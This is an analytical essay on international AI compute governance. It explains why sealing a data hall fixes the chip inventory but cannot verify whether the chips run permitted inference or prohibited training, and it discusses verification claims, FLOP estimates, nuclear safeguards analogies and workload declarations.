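# Why sealing a compute facility does not constrain the computation inside it

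## What a sealed data hall is and what it is meant to verify

A data hall is a room full of computers, usually one of several in a data centre. A data hall is sealed if an outside party, the verifier, has counted and identified its AI chips (processors such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic of neural networks) and its boundary has been under a facility seal ever since. The facility seal consists of guards, cameras, tamper-evident seals and access records, which together show whether anyone or anything has crossed the boundary. The operator is the company or government body that runs the hall. If the seal holds, the verifier can be confident that the chips it identified are still in the hall and that nobody has added others.

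Researchers propose sealed data halls to help enforce rules on AI, especially between states that do not trust each other. A typical rule would cap the size of the AI models that anyone may train. No state wants to hold back while a rival secretly carries on, so each wants to check on the other. Treaties containing such rules are so far only proposals. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article.

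### The hall and the work it does

The chips in the hall sit in servers, often eight to a server, and the servers sit in racks. Most large AI models need more than one chip, so operators join chips into groups that work as a single machine. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls such a group a pod and puts its size at dozens to hundreds of chips. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells a pod with 72 chips in one rack.

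The cables between chips are extremely fast, because chips that share a job must keep passing each other intermediate results. The cables to the outside world carry customers' requests and the answers to them, which is much less data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) takes 100 gigabits per second as typical for a single link at the edge of a data centre. A facility seal stops people and equipment from crossing the boundary unnoticed, but it does not affect either kind of cable. Data still crosses the boundary all day, and tracking it requires separate devices.

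A workload is a particular job run on the chips, defined by its code, model and data. The two kinds that matter most here are training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights, as when a chatbot service answers its customers. The same chips can do either.

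Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it uses, counted in FLOP. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s, an NVIDIA chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Each has a peak rate of roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at low (8-bit) precision. No real workload reaches the peak, but at 50 percent utilisation, which is realistic for training if slightly optimistic, the sixteen chips together perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At that rate they reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would take the same sixteen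 chips six years. A hall with thousands of chips could do it in days or weeks.

### Why the rules go through the chips

A rule on AI could in principle apply to the training data, the algorithms, the electricity, or the finished model's abilities instead of the amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy.

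The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, makes the usual case for focusing on computation, or "compute". Frontier training needs a lot of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware is bulky enough to notice, and its capacity is measurable. A state can withhold chips more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. Very few firms can make the chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the leading factories need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with the alternatives and reaches the same conclusion, because electricity has too many other uses to account for without prying into all of them,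 and stored algorithms take up too little space to find.

I would not lean equally on every part of this case.

What counts as "detectable" depends on how many chips are in one place. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A stray chip is even harder to find because, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it looks like any other computer from any distance. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Much of the case for a seal is that if a verifier loses track of a chip, finding it again may be very hard.

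The whole approach can also work only for a limited time. Algorithms improve, so a given number of chips yields a more capable model each year, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several distant sites. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute or capability can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences.

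### How a verifier would seal a hall

Under the draft treaty, each state first registers every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state updates the register at least every 90 days.

Inspectors then visit the hall to compare the list with the racks. They count the chips and check the unique identifiers of at least a random sample. They also need to check the building's design, because a hidden room could hold a second, undeclared set of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the designs of nuclear facilities, partly through visits during construction, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms or piping.

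Next the verifier closes the boundary, so that everything entering or leaving goes through a few monitored portals. Cameras inside point at the chips. These measures are modeled on arms control. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stand watch outside each other's former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and in some cases x-raying any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. The IAEA runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear installations worldwide.

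After that, the inspectors can mostly stay away. Harack and colleagues propose that they return at random times, whenever the verifier demands a special inspection, and whenever the operator wants to change the hardware. Hardware changes may be the most troublesome, because AI chips often fail and operators like to replace them quickly. An inspector ought to watch every repair, since someone could use it to secretly add or remove something. It is still unclear how much this would slow down a working hall. The draft treaty closes one gap by treating a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

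None of this requires new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate counting and identifying chips as highly feasible within a year, and jointly monitoring entrances within two. They expect the difficulty to be political, because a government has to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

### What the operator wants to keep secret

The seal is easier to accept because its cameras and sensors can detect tampering but not what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues consider this an advantage because the sensors, if the verifier installs them properly, do not weaken the operator's security.

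The operator has model weights, code and inference records to protect. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The code contains the methods that a developer's competitors would most like to have, and the inference records contain what customers typed. Scher and Thiergart think such material could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons if governments are running the projects. A list of chips and buildings is much less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though that information could be used for targeting.

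So a verifier can learn what is in the hall with fairly little sacrifice, but learning what the hall is doing requires a much larger one. The literature calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it shapes nearly every proposal for checking workloads. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the verifier may be a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor, and should be able to confirm a claim about how chips are used without necessarily seeing the details of the model. The operator, called the prover in the technical literature, must show that it complied. One way to reconcile transparency with security is to rerun a workload under controlled conditions. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers it trusts for the rerun, with the results compared and released only in a controlled, confidential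 form.

### Four claims to verify

What exactly must a verifier establish before concluding that an operator has kept to the rules? The most useful answer so far is the one that Baker and colleagues adapted from an IAEA framework. It begins with declarations. Operators report, preferably by technical means that keep the contents confidential, which large groups of chips they own and what they ran on them. Verification then comes down to four claims:

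- 1A: The declared uses are reported accurately. This fails if the operator says that a model came from certain code and data when it really came from something else.
- 1B: The declared uses obey the rules. An operator might report quite honestly that it trained on prohibited biological data, or that it released a model without a required approval, and hope that nobody notices.
- 2A: The known groups of chips have no large undeclared uses. This fails if the operator leaves a big training run out of its report.
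- 2B: There are no large hidden groups of chips, either inside known data centres or anywhere else.

The list is complete because every use of chips is either declared or undeclared. If the declared uses are as described and within the rules, and there are no undeclared uses on known or hidden chips, no violation remains. However, the list covers only "large" uses. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of high-end chips running for months, and do not promise to catch anything smaller.

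The four claims also do not average out. An operator bent on cheating will pick the claim that the verifier checks worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the smallest of the four chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(p<sub>1A</sub>, p<sub>1B</sub>, p<sub>2A</sub>, p<sub>2B</sub>)

Suppose a verifier would catch 99 percent of hidden clusters but only 10 percent of undeclared training runs on known chips. A sensible cheat would choose the undeclared training run, so the verifier's detection rate would be about 10 percent, and better guards at the door would not raise it. This figure is approximate, because an operator could also spread a violation over several claims as smaller violations. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each claim at half the overall threshold.

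A facility seal falls almost entirely under 2B. The main off-chip safeguard there is a chain of custody, a record of each chip's location and ownership from manufacture to destruction, backed by inspections. The seal covers the time a chip spends in the hall. It rules out a second cluster hidden behind a false wall and prevents the counted chips from being moved to a cluster elsewhere. Even for 2B, the seal is only a partial answer because it doesn't cover chips that were never registered. Finding those requires factory supervision, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

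Claims 1A, 1B and 2A all concern what the chips compute, which the seal does not verify. It helps only by fixing the number of chips whose time the operator has to account for. The draft treaty likewise brings the chips into declared facilities under Article V and deals with checking their use separately, under Article VII. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that even measuring power draw, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would give only "some clues" about the activity inside. Cankaya and colleagues address the computation instead. Their device records fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre, as evidence for 1A and 2A. They leave hidden clusters out of scope and assume that somebody else is already guarding the building.

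## What the seal leaves open, and how much training could fit inside

Suppose an operator has promised to use a sealed hall only for inference. The verifier has counted the chips, the seals are unbroken, and the cameras have recorded nobody carrying equipment in or out. If the operator then stops serving customers on half of the racks and starts training a large model on them, these checks will not detect the switch, because it doesn't require breaking a seal or moving equipment in or out.

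The general argument goes like this:

1. A facility seal registers people and objects that cross a boundary, or attempts to tamper with it.
2. A workload is a state of the hall's software.
3. The same chips can run permitted and prohibited workloads.
4. An operator switches between workloads by sending commands over cables that are already there, so no object has to cross the boundary.
5. The seal's record is therefore the same whichever workload the chips ran.

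Present-day chips can do both training and inference. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts from this fact. A government may know where every data centre is and still have no easy way to observe whether a developer is training a model for public benefit or for crime, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. If somebody built chips that were only good for inference, or cables too slow for training, the workload would depend on the hardware again and a seal could protect that arrangement.

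Operators routinely switch servers from one job to another without moving any hardware. A cloud provider may give the same servers to a different customer every few hours, and nobody has to enter the hall to do it.

The conclusion can also be put in terms of probability. Evidence should change a verifier's mind only if it is likelier under one hypothesis than under the other:

odds of a violation after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | violation) / P(record | no violation)

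An unbroken seal is equally likely whether or not the operator trains in secret, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A verifier who started with a 20 percent probability that the operator would train in secret should still have the same estimate after a year of unbroken seals. Better cameras don't help, because they make the record more reliable without making it depend on the workload.

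The fraction drops below 1 only for violations that need something to cross the boundary, such as extra chips. Whether a violation needs extra chips depends on how much computation the chips already inside can do.

### How much computation fits inside

An intact seal gives the verifier an inventory, and an inventory implies a ceiling on computation:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × seconds

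Consider a hall with 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is about what an H100 reaches at 16-bit precision. Suppose that training achieves 40 percent utilisation, a slightly more cautious figure than the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Then the hall performs:

- 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second
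- 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per day
- 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days

The example hall reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model whose training took more than that counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise, which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The article doesn't forbid such models, but the threshold is a useful marker of the size at which a large regulator starts to worry.

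| Training run | Size (FLOP) | Time on the whole hall | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, approval required above | 10<sup>22</sup> | 42 minutes | 4 |
| Draft treaty, banned above | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.9 days | about 320 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.7 days | about 960 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk presumed above | 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | about 3,200 |
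| Ten times the EU figure | 10<sup>26</sup> | 289 days | about 32,000 |

The last column matters because a cheater doesn't need the whole hall. About a third of the chips could finish a 10<sup>25</sup> training run in 90 days while the rest kept serving customers. A run just over the draft treaty's ban threshold would need 3 percent of the chips.

The EU counts training compute cumulatively. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total, along with the main pre-training run. Generating synthetic data is inference, so some of the chips contributing to a training run may in fact be doing only inference.

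Developers usually keep their training figures secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The example hall performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a full year, so it could have trained any one of those models in that time. The next day, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that many of the models took considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. To backslashN, this looked like really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

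That may be a little too gloomy. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. An operator with the chips may also lack Anthropic's methods. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a less skilled operator would need more computation for the same result. But methods spread and improve. In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone would miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, which the example hall could reach in about a month, compared with most of a year for 10<sup>26</sup>.

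Ten thousand chips is not a lot, either. Scher and colleagues already consider data centres ten times as big, and one with 100,000 of the same chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in under three days. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which amounts to roughly a ninefold increase by June 2026.

All of these times rest on the 40 percent figure, which is an estimate of what an operator would achieve in practice. A verifier who wants a guarantee has to assume that every chip runs at its peak all the time. The ceiling for 90 days is then 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the hall could reach 10<sup>25</sup> in less than twelve days. If the chips are twice as fast at 8-bit precision, as the H100 is, the ceiling doubles to about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The verifier can therefore conclude from the seal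 and the chips' specifications only that the hall performed no more than 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the quarter. That limit is sometimes useful, but it is five times what the hall could realistically do and sixteen times the EU's figure.

### Would a secret run get stuck at the boundary?

A defender of the seal might argue that a training run needs data and code as well as chips, and that these have to come from somewhere. They might add that the resulting model may be harmless as long as it stays in the hall, and that the inspectors would surely notice the run.

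The data and code needed for training may already be inside. Inspectors can't learn what is on the storage servers by counting chips, and a hall that used to train models, or that trains them for customers, will hold plenty of data and code. Anything missing can arrive as ordinary network traffic, because the cables to the outside stay connected.

Training doesn't need much network traffic, either. By a common rule of thumb, the FLOP in a training run equal six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computation. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that means roughly 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the data take up 23 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second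 link can carry in about half an hour, or in about two days at one percent of its capacity. The code is far smaller, and a model already in the hall can generate some of the training data for the next one.

The verifier could insist on wiping the storage and cutting the cables. A hall with no data and no connection could hardly train a language model, but it also could not serve customers, so few operators would agree to this. The verifier would still have to check that the storage was empty, because sealing the door does not show what is on the disks.

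The finished model can leave over the same link that brought the data in. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which the link can carry in 160 seconds, or in four and a half hours at one percent of capacity. Shavit points out that people can then copy the weights undetectably and even run the model on consumer GPUs, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does.

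But the weights never have to leave. The owner can run the model inside the hall and send out only what it produces, such as a piece of software or the answer to a research question. This output is a small amount of text that looks like what every customer of the hall receives. A training run also violates a rule like the draft treaty's as soon as it passes the limit, wherever the weights go afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security against the removal of weights as a way to monitor how people use a model, since the verifier then has to watch only the data centre that holds it, but this only helps if the verifier knows the model exists.

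Inspectors would see racks, cables and status lights, hear fans and feel warm air. They would find these in any busy facility, whatever its chips were computing. Training and inference can differ in power draw, but Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify workloads from such outside measurements if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise them. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give the inspectors correctly labelled examples for comparison.

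Inspectors could also ask to look at a screen, but it displays what the operator's software reports, so they would be relying on the operator's records rather than on what they can see themselves. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) divides the evidence in much the same way. Data centres and their power sources are visible, but evidence of how an operator has used them comes from logs and records of chip use, which inspectors compare with the inventory of chips.

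The people who work in the hall are probably a better source of evidence than the racks. An engineer may know about a secret run and report it, and Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. But the verifier could get such a report with or without a seal.

### Rules that a seal can nearly verify alone

Although the seal is poorly suited to rules about computation, it is still a good match for rules about objects, some of which are sensible.

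A seal can help verify a cap on the number of chips. If a treaty allows a site 10,000 chips, inspectors count 10,000, and the boundary then stays intact, the site has complied, whatever its chips compute. The draft treaty has a rule of this kind, which forbids groups of more than about sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. But a seal can only help show compliance in the hall it encloses.

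A ban on removing chips is even simpler to verify, because a facility seal detects removal directly. Such a ban might matter when a state has agreed not to re-export the chips, or when the verifier wants to keep them out of a hidden cluster.

The third case is a hall that has to stay switched off, for example during a pause in AI development. The rule here does concern computation, but it forbids every workload, so the verifier doesn't have to distinguish permitted workloads from prohibited ones. The only addition the seal needs is a power meter. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Finishing a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days would take about 320 chips drawing about 225 kilowatts, which would be hard to miss in a hall that is supposed to be off.

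Smaller runs are less obvious. A 10<sup>22</sup> run over the same 90 days takes four chips and less than 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. On the building's main supply, that could be hard to distinguish from the power used by the lights, cameras and heating, so the meter should go on the supply to the racks. Better still, the verifier could disconnect the racks and seal the connection. The guarded boundary also makes the meter more trustworthy, because anyone powering the chips another way would have to bring in a generator or a cable.

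A hall might also be too small to break the rule. Sixteen H100s running at full speed at 8-bit precision need about a year to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the verifier knows that a hall holds no more than that, it can ignore what they compute for quite a while. Scher and Thiergart's approach similarly sets aside facilities that cannot support a large run before checking the rest. This works only if the small hall operates on its own. They warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out one large run over a network, and that an operator hiding from a ban would have a reason to do this. The seal leaves the network cables connected, so the estimate for a single hall does not apply to several halls working together.

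Negotiators have previously limited a treaty to what they could verify. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley, who recounts this history, sees the two numbers as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. The episode is also a warning about chip caps and similar rules, because states can choose a rule that is easy to verify, and the activity that worried them may then continue where the rule does not apply.

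### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The IAEA has far more experience with seals than anyone in AI, yet it has never treated them as the main thing.

Nuclear safeguards rely mainly on material accountancy. A nuclear plant records how much uranium and plutonium came in, how much went out and how much should still be there, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) calls accountancy a measure of "fundamental importance" and says that containment and surveillance, its term for measures such as seals and cameras, complement it. The agency's 1972 model agreement ranked them the same way.

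Seals and cameras provide what is called continuity of knowledge. Inspectors measure a container of plutonium once and seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can assume that the contents have not changed and skip another measurement. The seal preserves an earlier finding but can't supply one that nobody has made. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took material, so the inspectors have to measure again to find out.

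People have occasionally suggested that the IAEA extend its use of seals. In *IAEA Concerns About Advanced Containment and Surveillance Concepts*, von Baeckmann and Powers, both writing from inside the agency, reported a concern that such ideas often rest on unrealistic assumptions and may lead to wrong expectations.

The purpose of sealing a data hall is to preserve inspectors' inventory of its chips. Chips are easier to account for than uranium in bulk, because they are separate items with serial numbers and can be counted exactly, while a plant that handles uranium in bulk always has some measurement error.

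The IAEA also looks for undeclared production at declared sites, as well as for missing material. Secret training in a sealed hall, which would breach claim 2A, is the equivalent. The closest parallel is an enrichment plant. Shavit notes that the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, depending on how long the operator runs them and in what configuration. A fence around the plant and a correct count of its centrifuges would not show which kind of uranium it is producing.

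Inspectors' approach to quantities also carries over fairly well to compute. The IAEA works with "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, below which it considers a bomb unlikely. It distinguishes abrupt diversion, of such a quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in many small amounts. A 10<sup>25</sup> job resembles abrupt diversion if it runs on the whole hall for 29 days, and protracted diversion if it runs on a third of the hall for 90 days.

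The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, and it has used these times to decide how quickly it must detect a diversion. They range from about 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. By comparison, the example hall could finish a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in 29 days and a run that the draft treaty would ban in under three days. An inspector who checked the hall's workloads every 90 days could arrive after three 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP runs had finished.

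The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails on what inspectors can find afterwards. Nuclear misuse involves physical material at every step. The *Safeguards Glossary* gives the example of an operator who secretly makes plutonium in a safeguarded reactor by irradiating undeclared uranium targets. The targets have to go into the reactor and come out, and a camera may record them. The reactor's heat output may also reveal the misuse, so the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the coolant in some research reactors. Enriching uranium to weapons grade requires feed material and yields a product that somebody must store. Inspectors also wipe surfaces in a plant and analyse the dust, which can reveal past work with nuclear material.

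Switching a data hall to prohibited training leaves little physical evidence. The operator can load different software in seconds or minutes, and no raw material goes missing. A chip used for a prohibited training run is physically the same afterwards as one used to serve customers, and once the operator has overwritten the memory and deleted the files, there may be nothing left to find. Chip-hours also leave no stockpile that an inspector could measure. Electricity use does show that the chips were busy, but serving customers would keep them busy too.

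Shavit proposes creating the trace artificially. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory, and inspectors could later ask the operator to show which training run those weights came from.

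## Writing the rule and the workload declaration

Today's chips keep no such trace, so a verifier has to start from the operator's own records and compare them with a rule. "No prohibited training" is too vague, because two honest inspectors could read the same records and disagree about whether the operator had complied. They might disagree about whether fine-tuning an existing model counts, or whether an operator that trains a model for a month, pauses, and resumes from the saved weights has done one run or two.

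A verifier can check a rule only if it refers to particular models, data and code. Baker and colleagues find that much of the verification work is the same for any rule. The verifier identifies which models, data and code the operator used, then runs the tests the agreement requires. They add that an operator can comply with the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose, for instance by training a dangerous model with fewer operations than the limit.

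### Four possible rules

To enforce a cap on the FLOP in each training run, like the draft treaty's, the verifier needs to learn fairly little about content. It doesn't need to know what the model is for, but it does need to know which jobs belong to the same run. In the example hall of 10,000 chips, a job on 300 chips for 90 days performs about 9.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under the treaty's threshold for a ban. Two such jobs are legal if they train separate models. If the second starts from the weights that the first produced, they form one run of twice that size, which the treaty would ban. The verifier therefore has to trace where each model's starting weights came from, which may be another hall.

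An inference-only rule doesn't require anyone to add up FLOP, because any job that changes a model's weights violates it. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines the verification task as establishing that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models, so the verifier also needs a list of those models.

Such a list can also be a rule in itself. One of Cankaya's sample rules that the United States and China might agree on would require a developer to get each AI system onto a whitelist before using it, even internally. The verifier then has to know exactly which weights were in the chips' memory. It can check this by comparing fingerprints, without seeing the weights, though somebody has to examine each model before approving it.

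The most demanding of the four is a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. It comes from a debate about "pacing" AI. The think tank IFP proposed in August 2026 that pacing should mean moving computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated AI research and towards serving customers, new applications and safety. To check this cap, the verifier has to learn the purpose of every job, which may be unclear even to the people running it. For example, an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

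The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, expects regulators to find this distinction very hard to draw. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests avoiding the problem by requiring companies to serve outside customers with at least, say, 70 percent of their compute, and to spend perhaps another 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that used the published share to improve its own models would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what it was for.

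A share cap does not limit the size of any one training run. If the cap were 15 percent and applied to the example hall alone, 1,500 chips could train full time and reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 193 days. A cap on single runs would limit their size, but researchers could still improve their algorithms in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang, in which unused improvements pile up and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once somebody approves the next big run. The newsletter essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends combining the rules, with a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a limit on individual runs as a backstop.

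### Where training and inference blur

The inference-only rule is harder to check than it looks, because a good deal of training now consists of inference. It seems the easiest of the four because each job either changes weights or doesn't.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are produced by ordinary inference, which doesn't change the weights. Rollouts make up a large fraction of the work, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on whether inference verification would delay AI development.

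The two steps can also take place in different buildings. A sealed hall could produce rollouts and send them out as text while a hidden site trained on them. In the essay's example, a developer generates rollouts on the 95 percent of its chips that are under inspection and secretly trains on the other 5 percent. This may be nearly as efficient as normal training, since several papers suggest that most rollouts contribute very little to training and that a developer can discard all but the most informative few percent. For the example hall, the same split requires about 530 chips elsewhere, and a verifier could not count on finding a site that small.

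One weakness of the plan is that the rollouts have to come from the model in training, which isn't on the approved list. Its developer would have to keep sending new versions into the hall. The essay's author thinks existing prototypes for checking inference are loose enough that a developer could do this anyway.

Even if every check works perfectly, an approved model can write training data for a different model while every job in the hall complies with the rule. An operator could also sell inference to an outside firm and buy back the generated text. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on what their customers type. Such promises concern how the outputs are used later, possibly years later, since a company could stockpile data during a pause and train on it afterwards.

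How much delay would inference verification buy, then? With current prototypes, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts it at close to nothing. Most of these measures work by restricting communication between servers, which would hamper ordinary training but not the production of rollouts. The author expects a delay of at least a year if verifiers achieve any one of three stricter standards:

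- They account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory.
- They erase the servers' memory every few minutes.
- They recompute outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data.

The 95 percent figure follows from the assumption about hidden chips. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of things like tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15 percent, and the author guesses that a state could hide 5 percent of its chips. If at most 5 percent of the inspected chips' work is unexplained, cheating inside the halls adds little to what the developer's hidden chips already provide.

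These are one person's estimates after about a week's work. They also assume that AI is not speeding up research, which looks doubtful in late 2026, when AI is doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. Faster research would shorten the year that developers would need to invent training methods that get around the restrictions. The author has since become more optimistic about the measures, though, and expects researchers to build prototypes of some of them within months.

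Lui warned in December 2026 against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. The alternative is training verification, which means checking that a training run stays within agreed limits. Lui accepts that this is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or recommend going straight to training verification.

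There is still a good case for starting with inference. *AI 2040*, an earlier plan by the AI Futures Project, has states verify inference first and training later. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that without any verification tools, a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the tools would let them switch back on. Even an imperfect check on inference would let a sealed hall go on serving customers, which makes a pause much cheaper. But the problem with rollouts suggests that Lui is right about where the effort should go. An inference-only rule may hold for a year or so, and states that spend that year only refining it will be unable to check the training they later want to allow.

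### What a declaration contains

Whichever rule the parties choose, the operator has to declare what it ran. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers the most concrete template so far. It proposes that each AI company log all its computing in chip-hours and put every job in one of four categories: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring for misuse. Dean and Larsen wrote the template for auditors working inside a cooperative company. A sealed hall whose operator might be hostile needs somewhat more.

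**Chips and time.** Dean and Larsen's log gives the type of chip, the hours used and the time window. In a sealed hall the verifier already has the serial numbers, so it can ask which chips ran each job. The operator then cannot assign the same chip to two jobs at once, or claim more chip-hours than the hall has. The example hall has 10,000 × 24 × 14 = 3.36 million chip-hours over two weeks, and the entries, including idle time, must add up to that total.

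**Model.** The log gives the model's name, but an operator can attach that name to any set of weights. A fingerprint of the weights identifies them exactly. For training, the verifier needs fingerprints of the starting and final weights, and preferably of the checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The verifier can use these fingerprints to tell whether one job continued another, which it must know to enforce a cap on FLOP per run.

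**Code and data.** The log entry for a research job lists its programs and datasets. The entry for an inference job lists the number of tokens and includes the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep their conversations. Without a transcript, a verifier has less to check the entry against.

The purpose field matters most for a cap on capabilities research, and it is the field that technical evidence supports least. The same code on the same chips may be training a better product or testing a safety method. Dean and Larsen would have AI systems and people classify jobs together, and would count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

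**Destination of outputs.** The log records whether the results of each inference job, for customers or for the company itself, feed into training. This includes rollouts, which count as the company's own inference. The log also links the company's own inference jobs to any AI research jobs they launched. An inference-only hall should also declare where its outputs go, because the training they feed may take place elsewhere.

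An entry for the example hall might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the verifier receives at first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 640 H100s in 80 servers | Serial numbers |
| Time window | 1 March 2027, 00:00, to 15 March, 00:00 | The times |
| Chip-hours | 215,040 (6.4 percent of the hall's total) | The number |
| Model | No. 12 on the approved list | Fingerprint of the weights |
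| Code | Software for serving the model | Fingerprint |
| Data | 770 billion tokens of requests and answers | The count, and a fingerprint of the text |
| Purpose | Serving customers | The category |
| Destination of outputs | Customer accounts; none kept for training | The statement, and a fingerprint of the account list |

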